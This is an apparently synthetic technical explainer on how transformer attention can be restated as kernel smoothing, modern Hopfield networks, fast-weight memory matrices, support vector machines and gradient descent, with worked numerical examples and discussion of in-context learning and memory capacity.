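# Transformer attention restated as simpler models: kernel smoothing, fast weights, support vector machines and gradient descent

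## How attention works, and what counts as restating it as a simpler model

Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, combines information from different places in its input. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) built a translation model around attention and dropped the step-by-step recurrent layers of earlier systems. Researchers have since restated attention as older models that are easier to analyse: a smoothing method from 1960s statistics, a memory matrix from the neural networks of the early 1990s, the support vector machine, and gradient descent, the standard procedure for fitting a model to data. People often summarise these restatements by saying that attention "is really" the simpler thing. That phrase can mean several different claims, some much stronger than others, and telling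 them apart requires some detail about how a transformer computes.

### Tokens, queries, keys and values

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Vaswani and colleagues used a list of about 37,000 for English and German together. The model stores a vector (a list of numbers, 512 long in the 2017 design) for each entry and replaces each token with its vector. Training adjusts these vectors along with the network's other numbers, or weights. Attention by itself does not take the order of tokens into account, so the model adds a second vector to each token's vector to encode the token's position.

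An attention head is a unit with three trained matrices. It multiplies a token's vector $x$ by each of them to get a query $q = W_Q x$, a key $k = W_K x$ and a value $v = W_V x$. To produce an output at one position, the head takes that position's query and computes its dot product with every key: it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The dot product serves as a score, and it is large when query and key are long and point the same way. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which gives positive attention weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

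$$\text{softmax attention:}\qquad o(q)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp(q\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are very small, which leaves little to train on. In a model that generates text, the sum runs only over the current token and earlier ones. The head masks later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero.

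For example, suppose the query is (1, 0) and three tokens have keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and values 10, 20 and 30. Without scaling, the scores are 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which sum to 4.086, so the attention weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The output is 0.665 × 10 + 0.245 × 20 + 0.090 × 30, or about 14.25.

The third key points directly opposite the query, yet its token still gets 9 per cent of the weight. Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, calls the name misleading for this reason, since human attention is selective and this operation gives some weight to everything available. A head is more selective when the differences between its scores are larger. Doubling the query to (2, 0) doubles those differences, which changes the attention weights to about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 and the output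 to about 11.5. A very long query in the same direction would return almost exactly 10. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the weights, so the example in the textbook chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values*, with scores 0, −1 and −2, gives the same three weights as the original query here.

### Taking out the exponential

Much of the theory concerns a simplified operation, linear attention, which omits the exponential. In its barest form it also omits the division:

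$$\text{linear attention:}\qquad o(q)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}(q\cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

On the same three tokens, the weights are now the raw scores 1, 0 and −1, and the output is 10 − 30 = −20. This is not an average of 10, 20 and 30, and dividing by the sum of the weights can't make it one because the sum is zero. In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) keep an average by applying a function $\phi$ with positive outputs to the queries and keys. The score becomes $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, and they divide by the sum as before. Their $\phi$ replaces each entry $x$ with $x+1$ if it is positive and with $e^x$ otherwise. In the example, this gives weights of about 0.466, 0.373 and 0.162 and an output near 17.0. The output is an average again, but its weights are more even than those softmax produces from the same vectors.

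Engineers want linear attention because the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, while softmax attention's grows with the square of the length. Theorists want it because they can prove things about it. The gap between −20 and 14.25 shows that a result about one operation may not hold for the other. Softmax attention also matters most in practice. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, still describes the transformer as the dominant architecture, with linear models and hybrids of the two as an active line of research.

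### The rest of the transformer

A single head produces one set of attention weights per position, so it has to blend everything into one average. The 2017 model therefore ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer, which can each give more weight to different tokens. Each head had its own matrices, and its keys and values had 64 entries. The model joined the heads' outputs end to end and multiplied the result by another matrix.

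The layer adds the result to the vector that came in, a step called the residual connection. A feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings it back to 512. A second residual connection adds the MLP's input to its output, and a normalisation step keeps the numbers in a steady range. Katharopoulos and colleagues write the whole layer as $T(x)=f(A(x)+x)$, where $A$ is attention and $f$ is the rest, and they note that $A$ is the only part that acts across positions.

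A transformer stacks such layers, each working on the output of the one below. After the last layer, another matrix and softmax turn the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The 2017 translation model had six layers on the input side and six on the output side. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, whose largest version has 96 layers with 96 heads each, or 9,216 heads in total. A restatement of attention usually concerns one head or one layer. Even a perfect restatement would not simplify the MLPs or explain what thousands of heads compute when each takes its input from the layers beneath.

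### In-context learning

Several of the restatements aim to explain in-context learning, in which a language model improves at a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its trained weights. For example, when given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a model continues with "dog". On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent correctly with no examples, 68.0 per cent with one, and 71.2 per cent with as many as the researchers fitted into the prompt.

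Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition and describes the process as activating knowledge from pretraining, the first phase of training on ordinary text. Others think that pretraining teaches the network a general learning algorithm, which it then runs on the prompt. Gan and colleagues divide the literature into roughly these camps and call the mechanism an open question.

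Translation is a poor test of the second view, because nobody can say what the ideal learner would answer after two examples. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, replaced it with a task where the ideal answer is a formula. In in-context linear regression, the experimenter draws a random vector $w$ and random inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$, computes the outputs $y_i = w\cdot x_i$, and gives the model the sequence

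$$(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{query}}).$$

The model must predict $w\cdot x_{\text{query}}$. Every prompt has a new $w$, so the model has to infer it from the pairs. Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on such prompts, using vectors with 20 entries. Given 20 or more noiseless pairs, least squares, the classical fitting method, recovers $w$ exactly. The transformer's squared error, divided by the dimension, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Recall cannot explain this accuracy, because even the best of the 32 million vectors $w$ used in training would have given an error of around 0.2.

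Unlike GPT-3, which was trained on text, this network was trained only on regression prompts. The regression task has still become the standard test bed, and much of the disagreement about the restatements is about how far results on it generalize.

### Four meanings of "attention is really X"

The most secure claim is an exact identity, meaning that the rewritten formula gives the same output as the original for any weights, trained or random. Algebra can prove it, and one mismatch on random numbers would refute it. Two of the restatements are identities. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) rewrites softmax attention as a kernel smoother, which makes a prediction by averaging known outputs according to how similar their inputs are to the new one. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that linear attention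 equals a memory matrix, the "fast weights", which the network updates at each token and reads with the query. The second identity holds only if the softmax is removed or replaced with something simpler. Because both identities hold for random weights as well as trained ones, neither can by itself explain what a network learned in training.

A construction claims less about any actual network. Someone chooses weights by hand and shows by calculation that a transformer with those weights would carry out X. The restatement as gradient descent began with a construction. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) give matrices for one linear-attention head that make its output on a regression prompt equal to one step of gradient descent on the examples. Such a step is a small correction to a linear model in the direction that reduces its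 squared error. This proves that the architecture can carry out the step, but not that training ever finds such weights. Hand-picked weights can also have features that no trained model would plausibly share. For example, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that one of the matrices contains the step size divided by the number of examples. Weights built for ten examples would therefore take a step twice as large as intended on a prompt with twenty.

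A theorem about training closes part of that gap by proving that optimisation leads to X in a stated setting. One approach is to find the weights with the lowest possible loss (the error that training tries to reduce). *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) does this for a single layer of linear attention on regression prompts and shows that any such weights implement one step of gradient descent. Showing that training actually reaches the lowest loss requires a further proof. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) give one in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* for a single layer of linear attention, assuming a suitable random start and an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and unlimited data.

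The remaining restatement, as a support vector machine, is also a claim about training, and it keeps the softmax. A support vector machine separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that the combined key and query weights of one attention layer grow without limit as training continues. They grow in the direction that separates one chosen token in each input from the rest by the widest gap. Like lengthening the query in the worked example, this growth drives the attention weights towards a single token. The main theorems apply when the layer that reads the output is fixed and only the key and query weights are trained. Under weaker conditions, the chosen token may be only a local optimum. All such results depend on conditions like these. Zhang and colleagues found that their own trained layer,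 which provably learns linear regression, fails when the inputs in the prompt come from a different distribution than in training.

Most readers take "attention is really X" to mean that a trained model, in use, computes what X computes. No proof about idealised training can establish this for a particular language model, so it has to be tested by measurement. Similar accuracy is weak evidence, since quite different algorithms can score alike. Shen and colleagues count an algorithm as equivalent to in-context learning only if a model with the examples in its prompt answers every test input exactly as the same model would after the algorithm had updated its weights on those examples. Reordering the examples must therefore affect both in the same way. Gradient descent on all the examples at once averages over them and ignores their order, but language models' answers change with the order.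 This counts against that version of gradient descent, though it does not by itself rule out variants that take the examples one at a time.

Better evidence comes from inside the network. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on regression, blended its weights with their hand-built ones, and found that the blend had the same loss as either, which is hard to explain unless the two are nearly the same solution. Attention weights alone are weaker evidence, because a token can receive a large weight and contribute nothing if its value vector is zero. Which model is tested matters as much as what is measured. Shen and colleagues distinguish the hypothesis that some weights make a transformer run gradient descent on a given task from the hypothesis that any weights produced by ordinary pretraining do so on every well-defined task. Experiments on networks trained only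 on regression support the first hypothesis, but the second needs tests on pretrained language models.

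## Softmax attention is a kernel smoother: the derivation and its limits

In 1964 Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each published a way to draw a curve through scattered data without first assuming its shape. Take a table of children's ages and heights. To estimate the typical height at seven and a half, the method averages all the heights in the table, with the largest weights on children close to that age. For data pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x$, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator is

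$$\hat m(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{K(x,x_i)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}K(x,x_l)}\,y_i$$

where the kernel $K$ scores how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which shrinks as the distance between the inputs grows. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how fast it shrinks. With a bandwidth of six months, the estimate depends mostly on children between about six and a half and eight and a half. With a bandwidth of fifty years, it is close to the average height of everyone in the table.

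An attention head has the same form. The query takes the place of $x$, the keys take the place of the $x_i$, the values take the place of the $y_i$, and $\exp(q\cdot k/\sqrt d)$ is the kernel. Tsai and colleagues wrote this match in a general form with four interchangeable parts:

$$\text{Attention}(x_q)=\sum_{x_k\in M(x_q)}\frac{k(x_q,x_k)}{\sum_{x'\in M(x_q)}k(x_q,x')}\,v(x_k)$$

| Part | Height example | Attention head in the 2017 transformer |
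|---|---|---|
| Feature space (what the kernel compares) | Ages | Tokens, each a content vector plus a position vector |
| Kernel $k$ | Gaussian in the age difference | $\exp(W_Qx_q\cdot W_Kx_k/\sqrt d)$ |
| Value function $v$ | Measured height | $W_Vx_k$ |
| Mask $M$ | Every child in the table | Every token, or only the current and earlier ones when generating text |

Later transformers change the kernel, the mask or both. The 2017 model adds the content and position vectors and applies a single kernel to the sum. Transformer-XL, a 2019 language model, instead multiplies a kernel for content by a kernel for position. It also enlarges the mask to include stored text from before the current passage. The Sparse Transformer shrinks the mask to a subset of the earlier tokens. Tsai and colleagues trained models with other kernels.

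Any method that gives each token a positive weight and divides by the total fits this definition, so "attention is a kernel smoother" means little more than "attention is a weighted average" until we specify the kernel. Shalizi's argument that attention is an old method under a new name starts from the fact that attention fits the definition. It is more informative that the kernel in softmax attention is a Gaussian multiplied by one extra factor.

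### From dot products to distances

The derivation expands the squared distance between a query and a key. Here $\|k\|$ is the Euclidean length of the key $k$.

$$\|q-k_j\|^2=\|q\|^2+\|k_j\|^2-2\,q\cdot k_j$$

Solving for $q\cdot k_j$, dividing by $\sqrt d$ and taking exponentials gives

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right)=\exp\!\left(\frac{\|q\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|q-k_j\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{\|k_j\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\right)$$

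The factor with the query's length is the same for every token, so it cancels when the head divides by the sum. The factor with the key's length differs from token to token and stays. The attention weight on token $j$ is therefore

$$a_j=\frac{w_j\,\exp(-\|q-k_j\|^2/2\sqrt d)}{\sum_l w_l\,\exp(-\|q-k_l\|^2/2\sqrt d)},\qquad w_j=\exp\!\left(\frac{\|k_j\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\right)$$

Ilin, Sushko and Krishna (2026), in *DiScoFormer*, prove this formula for queries and keys of any length. If all the keys have the same length, $w_j$ cancels too, and the head is exactly a Gaussian smoother. Some accounts assume equal lengths and so state the Gaussian result without the extra factor. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) uses the identity $\tfrac12\|k-q\|^2=1-k\cdot q$, which holds for unit vectors. Nguyen, Joshi and Salim (2024), in *Spectraformer*, keep both length factors because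 they want to approximate softmax attention with less computation, and the Gaussian part is the easier one to approximate.

The hand-worked head from the previous section shows what the factor does. Its query is (1, 0), its keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and its scores are not divided by $\sqrt d$. The squared distances from the query to the keys are 0, 2 and 4, so the Gaussian kernel with $\sigma=1$ gives 1, 0.368 and 0.135. Dividing these by their sum gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the same weights as softmax. The agreement is exact because all three keys have length one.

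Stretching the first key to (2, 0) increases its distance from the query from 0 to 1. A Gaussian smoother would therefore cut its weight to about 0.547, but softmax attention raises it to about 0.844 because the key's dot product with the query has doubled. The key's length factor grows from 1.65 to 7.39, which outweighs the effect of the added distance. The attention output falls from 14.25 to about 12.0, whereas the Gaussian smoother's would rise to about 15.7.

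Craig and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised learning pays attention*, note that long vectors can dominate attention weights in this way. But lengthening a key that points away from the query lowers its weight. If the third key stretches to (−2, 0) while the others keep their original places, its weight falls from 0.090 to 0.035, because its dot product with the query becomes more negative.

It is tempting to read $w_j$ as a fixed importance that each token carries regardless of the query. Serret and Grigori (2026), in *Kernel-based Interpolatory Methods for Context Compression of Attention Mechanisms*, prove something that undercuts this reading: adding the same vector to every key leaves attention unchanged. It only adds the same constant to every score, which softmax ignores, but it does change the keys' lengths. Shift the three original keys by (1, 0), so that they become (2, 0), (1, 1)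 and (0, 0). The weights are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Yet all three keys are now at distance 1 from the query, so the Gaussian part treats them alike and the length factor accounts for the whole difference. Before the shift it accounted for none of it. How much of a head's behaviour comes from distance and how much from key length thus depends on where one puts the origin, and a large length factor alone does not make a token an attention sink, one that draws heavy weight from nearly every query. (Moving the query does change the weights, which is why Craig and Tibshirani, who shift queries and keys together, say that attention lacks the Gaussian's indifference to translation.)

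The factor can vary too much across keys to be ignored. Serret and Grigori, who compress the stored keys and values of language models, report that it spans several orders of magnitude, enough to make their equations numerically unstable. They subtract the average key from every key before solving the equations, which usually makes the factors more similar. Moderate differences in key length can produce such a spread. With 128 entries per key, a key of length 15 has a factor about 250 times that of a key of length 10.

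### Temperature, bandwidth and normalised keys

Many implementations divide scores by an adjustable number $\tau$, the temperature, before the softmax. Comparing $\exp(q\cdot k/\tau)$ with the Gaussian kernel gives $\tau=\sigma^2$, so the bandwidth is the square root of the temperature. The transformer's usual divisor $\sqrt d$ is a temperature. The 2017 model's keys have 64 entries, so its temperature is 8 and its bandwidth is about 2.83.

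The algebra gives a bandwidth of $d^{1/4}$, so the kernel widens as the number of entries in each key, $d$, grows. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (Fokoué, 2026) instead gives $1/\sqrt d$, which would make the kernel narrower. Its formula for the best number of heads relies on this narrowing, so the formula does not apply to standard attention.

The width depends on the query's length as well as the divisor. Doubling the query, as in the worked example, has the same effect as halving the temperature. Training can therefore adjust a head's bandwidth through the query and key matrices, and since queries differ in length, the bandwidth can differ from token to token. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) analyses this as an attention window. A narrow window averages few examples, so noise in them affects the prediction more, but those examples lie close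 to the query, so they distort the prediction less. If every function in training is constant, the best window is infinitely wide. All scores are then zero, and the head returns the plain average of the examples, which cancels as much noise as possible. Linear attention can't adjust its window this way, because multiplying all its scores by ten multiplies every weight by ten and leaves their proportions unchanged.

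Some recent transformers normalise queries and keys, rescaling each to a fixed length before taking dot products. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Local Linear Attention* that this makes softmax attention exactly Gaussian smoothing. Normalising the keys is enough, because the factor that depends on the query's length cancels in the softmax. Normalising the queries as well gives them all the same bandwidth. With vectors of length one and a temperature of 8, no token can receive more than about 1.28 times the weight of another, so a selective head needs a much lower temperature or a longer fixed length. If the model multiplies each entry by a separate trained number after normalising, the lengths become unequal again and the match is no longer exact.

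Adding entries to each token can also let the head cancel the length factor. Ilin and colleagues append the token's squared length, which suitable query and key matrices can then subtract from the score. Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, had earlier appended all products of pairs of entries, with the same effect. They used the resulting smoother to approximate the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving system from noisy measurements, to any desired accuracy. Both results use weights chosen by hand rather than learned in training.

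Ilin and colleagues also trained a four-layer transformer with about 800,000 parameters to estimate how densely points cluster in different regions, a task for which Gaussian smoothing is the classical tool. In the first layer, the attention weights averaged over the heads closely matched Gaussian kernel weights. Individually, however, three heads favoured points at short or middle range, four favoured particular directions, and one put its weight on faraway points. That last head still fits the definition of Tsai and colleagues, but it does the opposite of what statisticians call smoothing.

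### Where the statistical analogy breaks down

As a function of two vectors in one space, $\exp(q\cdot k/\sqrt d)$ is a kernel in the strict sense. Serret and Grigori write it as a dot product between infinitely long feature vectors, derived from the Taylor series of the exponential. But a head multiplies one token by $W_Q$ and the other by $W_K$ before comparing them, so the kernel is not symmetric as a function of the tokens. In Craig and Tibshirani's example, "Harvey played with Jonny on the swings before he went home", the word "he" may give a large weight to "Harvey", while "Harvey" gives more weight to "played". Closeness in age, by contrast, is always symmetric. A token may even give more weight to another token than to itself. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that their "kernel" need be neither symmetric nor positive semi-definite, so theorems about kernels in the strict sense do not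 automatically apply to it.

The values differ as well. A child's height and age are separate measurements, and the smoother estimates how they relate. A head computes both its keys and its values from the same token vectors, using matrices that training adjusts to help later layers. Ordinary text usually isn't divided into inputs and outputs. In-context regression is closer to the statistical setting because the prompt contains real input–output pairs, and a head can put the inputs in its keys and the outputs in its values.

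Statisticians normally choose a kernel in advance and tune only its bandwidth. A transformer learns its kernel, so its measure of similarity depends on what helps prediction. Craig and Tibshirani consider this the important difference from the 1964 method, in which similarity depends on the inputs alone. They applied the idea to ordinary data tables by fitting a separate linear model for each new case, with more weight on rows that resemble it in ways relevant to the outcome, and blending it with one model fitted to the whole table. The blended model beat the single linear model on 11 of 12 public datasets. In their experiments, similarity weights from a random forest (a collection of decision trees) did far better than softmax weights from a simple dot product.

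The guarantees of smoothing theory also depend on how the data arise. Fokoué lists the usual assumptions that the pairs are independent draws from one distribution and that they reflect a smooth function, which the smoother estimates. Under these conditions, the estimate approaches the true function as data accumulate. But words in a sentence are not independent draws, and above the first layer each key already mixes information from many tokens. There is also no fixed function for the head to converge to. Fokoué also treats several heads as repeated estimates of one quantity, combined by a weighted average, and concludes that heads should differ so that their errors cancel. In a standard transformer, however, each head has its own value matrix, and a further matrix combines the heads' outputs without averaging them, so the heads may differ because they compute different things.

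So the identity does not imply that the statistical guarantees for kernel smoothers hold for attention. Any property that follows from the formula alone still applies, including a well-known weakness.

### The smoother fits a local constant

Suppose someone wants to summarise the values near a query by a single vector $c$ and chooses the $c$ that minimises the weighted squared error

$$\sum_j a_j\,\|v_j-c\|^2$$

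The constant $c$ that minimises the weighted squared error $\sum_j a_j\|v_j-c\|^2$ is $c=\sum_j a_jv_j$, the output of the head. A kernel smoother therefore fits a constant around each query and ignores any slope in the data. This does little harm in the middle of evenly spread data, because the errors from neighbours on either side of the query cancel. At the edge, all the neighbours are on one side, so the errors don't cancel.

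A Gaussian kernel smoother with bandwidth 1, given three points on the line $y=x$ at $x=0$, 1 and 2, returns the correct value of 1 at $x=1$. At $x=2$ its weights are 0.078, 0.348 and 0.574, and it returns about 1.50 instead of 2. At $x=3$ it returns about 1.79. It could never return 3, because an average with positive weights cannot exceed the largest value in it. Softmax attention has the same restriction, whatever its kernel.

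For the interior of the data, Fokoué quotes the textbook approximation of the bias. In one dimension, with $m$ the true function and $p$ the density of the inputs, it is

$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left[m''(x)+\frac{2\,m'(x)\,p'(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

The $m''$ term comes from curvature, because averaging flattens peaks and fills in valleys. The other term appears when the function slopes and the data are denser on one side, which pulls the average towards the values on that side. A smaller bandwidth reduces both terms but makes the estimate noisier.

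Local linear regression, the standard remedy, fits a weighted straight line around each query and reads off its height there. Zuo and colleagues turned it into an attention operation. For each query it solves

$$\min_{b,\,W}\ \frac12\sum_j \kappa_j\,\|v_j-b-W(k_j-q)\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

and returns $b$. Here $\kappa_j$ is the kernel weight on token $j$, $W$ is the local slope, and $\lambda$ limits how steep it can be. In the example, with $\lambda=0$, the answer at $x=2$ is exactly 2. The same answer comes from averaging the three outputs with weights of −0.067, 0.133 and 0.933. The negative weight is what lets the method continue a trend past the data, and softmax cannot produce one.

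Zuo and colleagues prove how much a local linear fit can improve on the smoother, given $n$ independent samples in $d$ dimensions. If the function changes steeply at the edge of the data, the smoother's average squared error falls no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, even with the best bandwidth. The local linear fit achieves $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. Unless the function is linear, a single linear fit to all the data eventually does worse than both, because its error never falls below some fixed level. Both the smoother and the local linear fit improve much more slowly as the number of dimensions grows. With 64 dimensions, halving the error at these rates takes about 5 million times as much data for the smoother and about 130,000 times as much for the local linear fit. If heads that work well on a few thousand tokens are estimating anything, their keys must vary along far fewer directions than they have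 entries, or the function must be much simpler than the theorem allows for.

In their main test, Zuo and colleagues gave each method 1,024 key–value pairs, divided into segments that each had a different linear rule and region of inputs. They applied the operations directly, without training any query or key matrices. Local linear attention improved as more pairs from the current segment arrived, but softmax attention did not. MesaNet, which fits one linear model to everything so far, was more accurate in the first segment, when a single rule was enough, but fell behind once the rule changed. In small trained models, local linear attention also did best at regression and at recalling which value went with which key, but it only matched softmax at tracking items as they swapped places. It requires much more computation because it must solve a system of equations for every query, and Zuo and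 colleagues leave open how useful it would be for large language models.

Abdullaev and Nguyen (2025), in *Transformer Meets Twicing*, address a related problem, that repeated averaging removes detail. In an image classifier, they found that token vectors grew more alike from layer to layer, until their average cosine similarity was just under 0.9 (at 1 they would all point the same way). Their remedy, twicing, is a bias correction from the 1970s. It smooths the data, smooths what the first pass missed, and adds the two results. This replaces the matrix of attention weights, $A$, with $2A-A^2$. A pattern that one round of smoothing shrinks to 0.5 of its size would shrink to 0.016 after six rounds, but only to about 0.18 with twicing. The supporting theory is a rough guide at best, because it treats the kernel as symmetric and the layers as repetitions of one smoothing step, leaving out the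 MLPs and the change of weights between layers.

### The same formula as an associative memory

Softmax attention also matches a modern form of the Hopfield network, a 1982 model of memory that stores patterns and recovers one from a partial or noisy cue. The network changes its state step by step, lowering a quantity called energy, until it settles. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) devised an energy for which one step replaces the state $\xi$ with $\sum_i p_i x_i$, where the $x_i$ are the stored patterns and $p$ is the softmax of the scores $\beta\,x_i\cdot\xi$. If the patterns are the keys, the state is the query and $\beta=1/\sqrt d$, this step is an attention head that averages its own keys. Multiplying the result by another matrix gives an average of values, but those values are functions of the keys, whereas a transformer computes them from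 the tokens with an independent matrix. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) accordingly states the match for a single head whose projection matrices are all the identity. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one step nearly recovers a stored pattern if it is well separated from the others, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. Where patterns crowd together, the network settles near the average of a cluster, or of all of them, much as a kernel smoother averages many data points when its bandwidth is wide compared with the gaps between them. A transformer layer takes only one step, so the results about where the network settles do not describe it, but the one-step result does bear on how sharply a head can pick out a key. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) identifies attention with a limiting case of a more general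 network that has additional hidden states, so the match covers only part of the Hopfield family.

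## Linear attention is a memory matrix written at each token

A modern Hopfield network stores each of its patterns separately, and a softmax head in a language model likewise stores the key and value of every earlier token. Linear attention can instead combine all the keys and values into one matrix of fixed size. This gives exactly the same output as keeping them separate, because linear attention's multiplications can be reordered without changing the result.

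### Regrouping the sum

Without the exponential, the output of a head at token $t$ is

$$o_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}(q_t\cdot k_j)\,v_j=\sum_{j=1}^{t}v_j\,(k_j^\top q_t)=\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{t}v_jk_j^\top\Big)q_t=M_tq_t$$

The product $v_jk_j^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th entry of the value times the $b$-th entry of the key. The query does not appear inside the last bracket. The model can therefore build the bracket one token at a time, before it knows what the query will be:

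$$M_t=M_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top,\qquad M_0=0$$

The three tokens used earlier have keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and values 10, 20 and 30. Since the values are single numbers, the matrix has one row. The outer products are (10, 0), (0, 20) and (−30, 0), which add up to (−20, 20). Multiplying the matrix by the query (1, 0) gives −20, the same answer as before. Multiplying it by the query (0, 1) gives 20, without going back to the tokens.

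Versions that apply a function $\phi$ and divide by the sum of the weights need one extra vector, $z_t=\sum_j\phi(k_j)$, and the output becomes $M_t\phi(q_t)/(z_t\cdot\phi(q_t))$. With the $\phi$ of Katharopoulos and colleagues, the example gives $M=(51.0,\,80)$, $z=(3.37,\,4)$ and $\phi(q)=(2,\,1)$. The output is 182.1 / 10.7, or about 17.0, which again agrees with the direct calculation. Softmax attention cannot be rewritten this way, because it applies the exponential to each complete dot product, so the query cannot be factored out of the sum.

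This saves a lot of memory on long texts. If keys and values have 64 entries each, the matrix holds 4,096 numbers however long the text is. A softmax head stores 128 numbers per token, so it holds as many numbers as the matrix at 32 tokens and 128 times as many at 4,096 tokens.

Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, point out that if the original and regrouped forms always agree, a head without softmax gains nothing from keeping a complete list of keys and values. The growing store of a softmax head is useful only because softmax can pick out one key among many.

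### Fast weights before transformers

In an ordinary neural network, the weights stay fixed after training. Several researchers in the 1980s saw this as a limitation, and in 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut built a network with a second set of weights that learned faster. In 1991 and 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed training one network to change another's weights, which nobody had yet done. In his design, a "slow" network trained by gradient descent takes each input and rewrites the weights of a "fast" network.

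A network would need many outputs to produce a whole weight matrix, so Schmidhuber's slow network produced two vectors, and the system added their outer product to the fast matrix. For a 64 by 64 matrix, the slow network outputs 128 numbers per step instead of 4,096. The system then passed the matrix through an activation function and multiplied it by the current input to get the output. Linear attention omits that activation function and reads the matrix with a separate query, but it updates the matrix in the same way. In current terms, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values are the slow weights, and $M_t$ holds the fast ones.

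Teuvo Kohonen described a memory made of outer products in 1972, and Karl Steinbuch had built something similar in 1961. Schlag and colleagues stress that the 1991 network was new because it learned which patterns to associate. Irie and Gershman trace the algebra to 1964, when Mark Aizerman and colleagues showed that a perceptron (a simple linear classifier) can be written either with a weight matrix or as a sum of similarities to its training examples.

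Jimmy Ba and colleagues applied this algebra to fast weights and attention in 2016. Katharopoulos and colleagues derived it again in 2020 to reduce the compute transformers need, and called the result a linear transformer. In 2021, Schlag and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, showed that linear transformers are equivalent to the fast weight networks of the 1990s, except that those networks lacked the division by $z_t\cdot\phi(q_t)$, which most later linear models have also dropped.

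### How much the matrix can hold

Suppose a query equals one of the stored keys, $k_i$. The head returns

$$M k_i=\|k_i\|^2\,v_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(k_j\cdot k_i)\,v_j$$

The first term is the correct value if $k_i$ has length one. The rest is interference from every other key that is not orthogonal to $k_i$. At most $d$ nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal in $d$ dimensions, so a purely additive memory can return at most $d$ arbitrary values without error.

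Schlag and colleagues tested this by training models on lists of random key–value pairs followed by one of the keys. With keys of 64 entries, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. With functions $\phi$ that expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 entries, errors began near those numbers of pairs. Softmax attention did best but also failed to converge fully with more than 500 keys.

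Exact recall is a strict standard. A language model only has to give the right token a higher score than its rivals, and some interference does no harm if it is too weak to change the winner. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, prove how many random associations a $d\times d$ matrix can hold by this looser standard. In the limit of large $d$, the number $n$ satisfies

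$$2\,n\log n = d^2$$

For $d=64$ the formula gives roughly 350 pairs, over five times the limit for exact recall, but it assumes the best possible matrix, chosen using all the pairs. For a plain sum of outer products, they prove success only up to $8\,n\log n=d^2$, or about 110 pairs.

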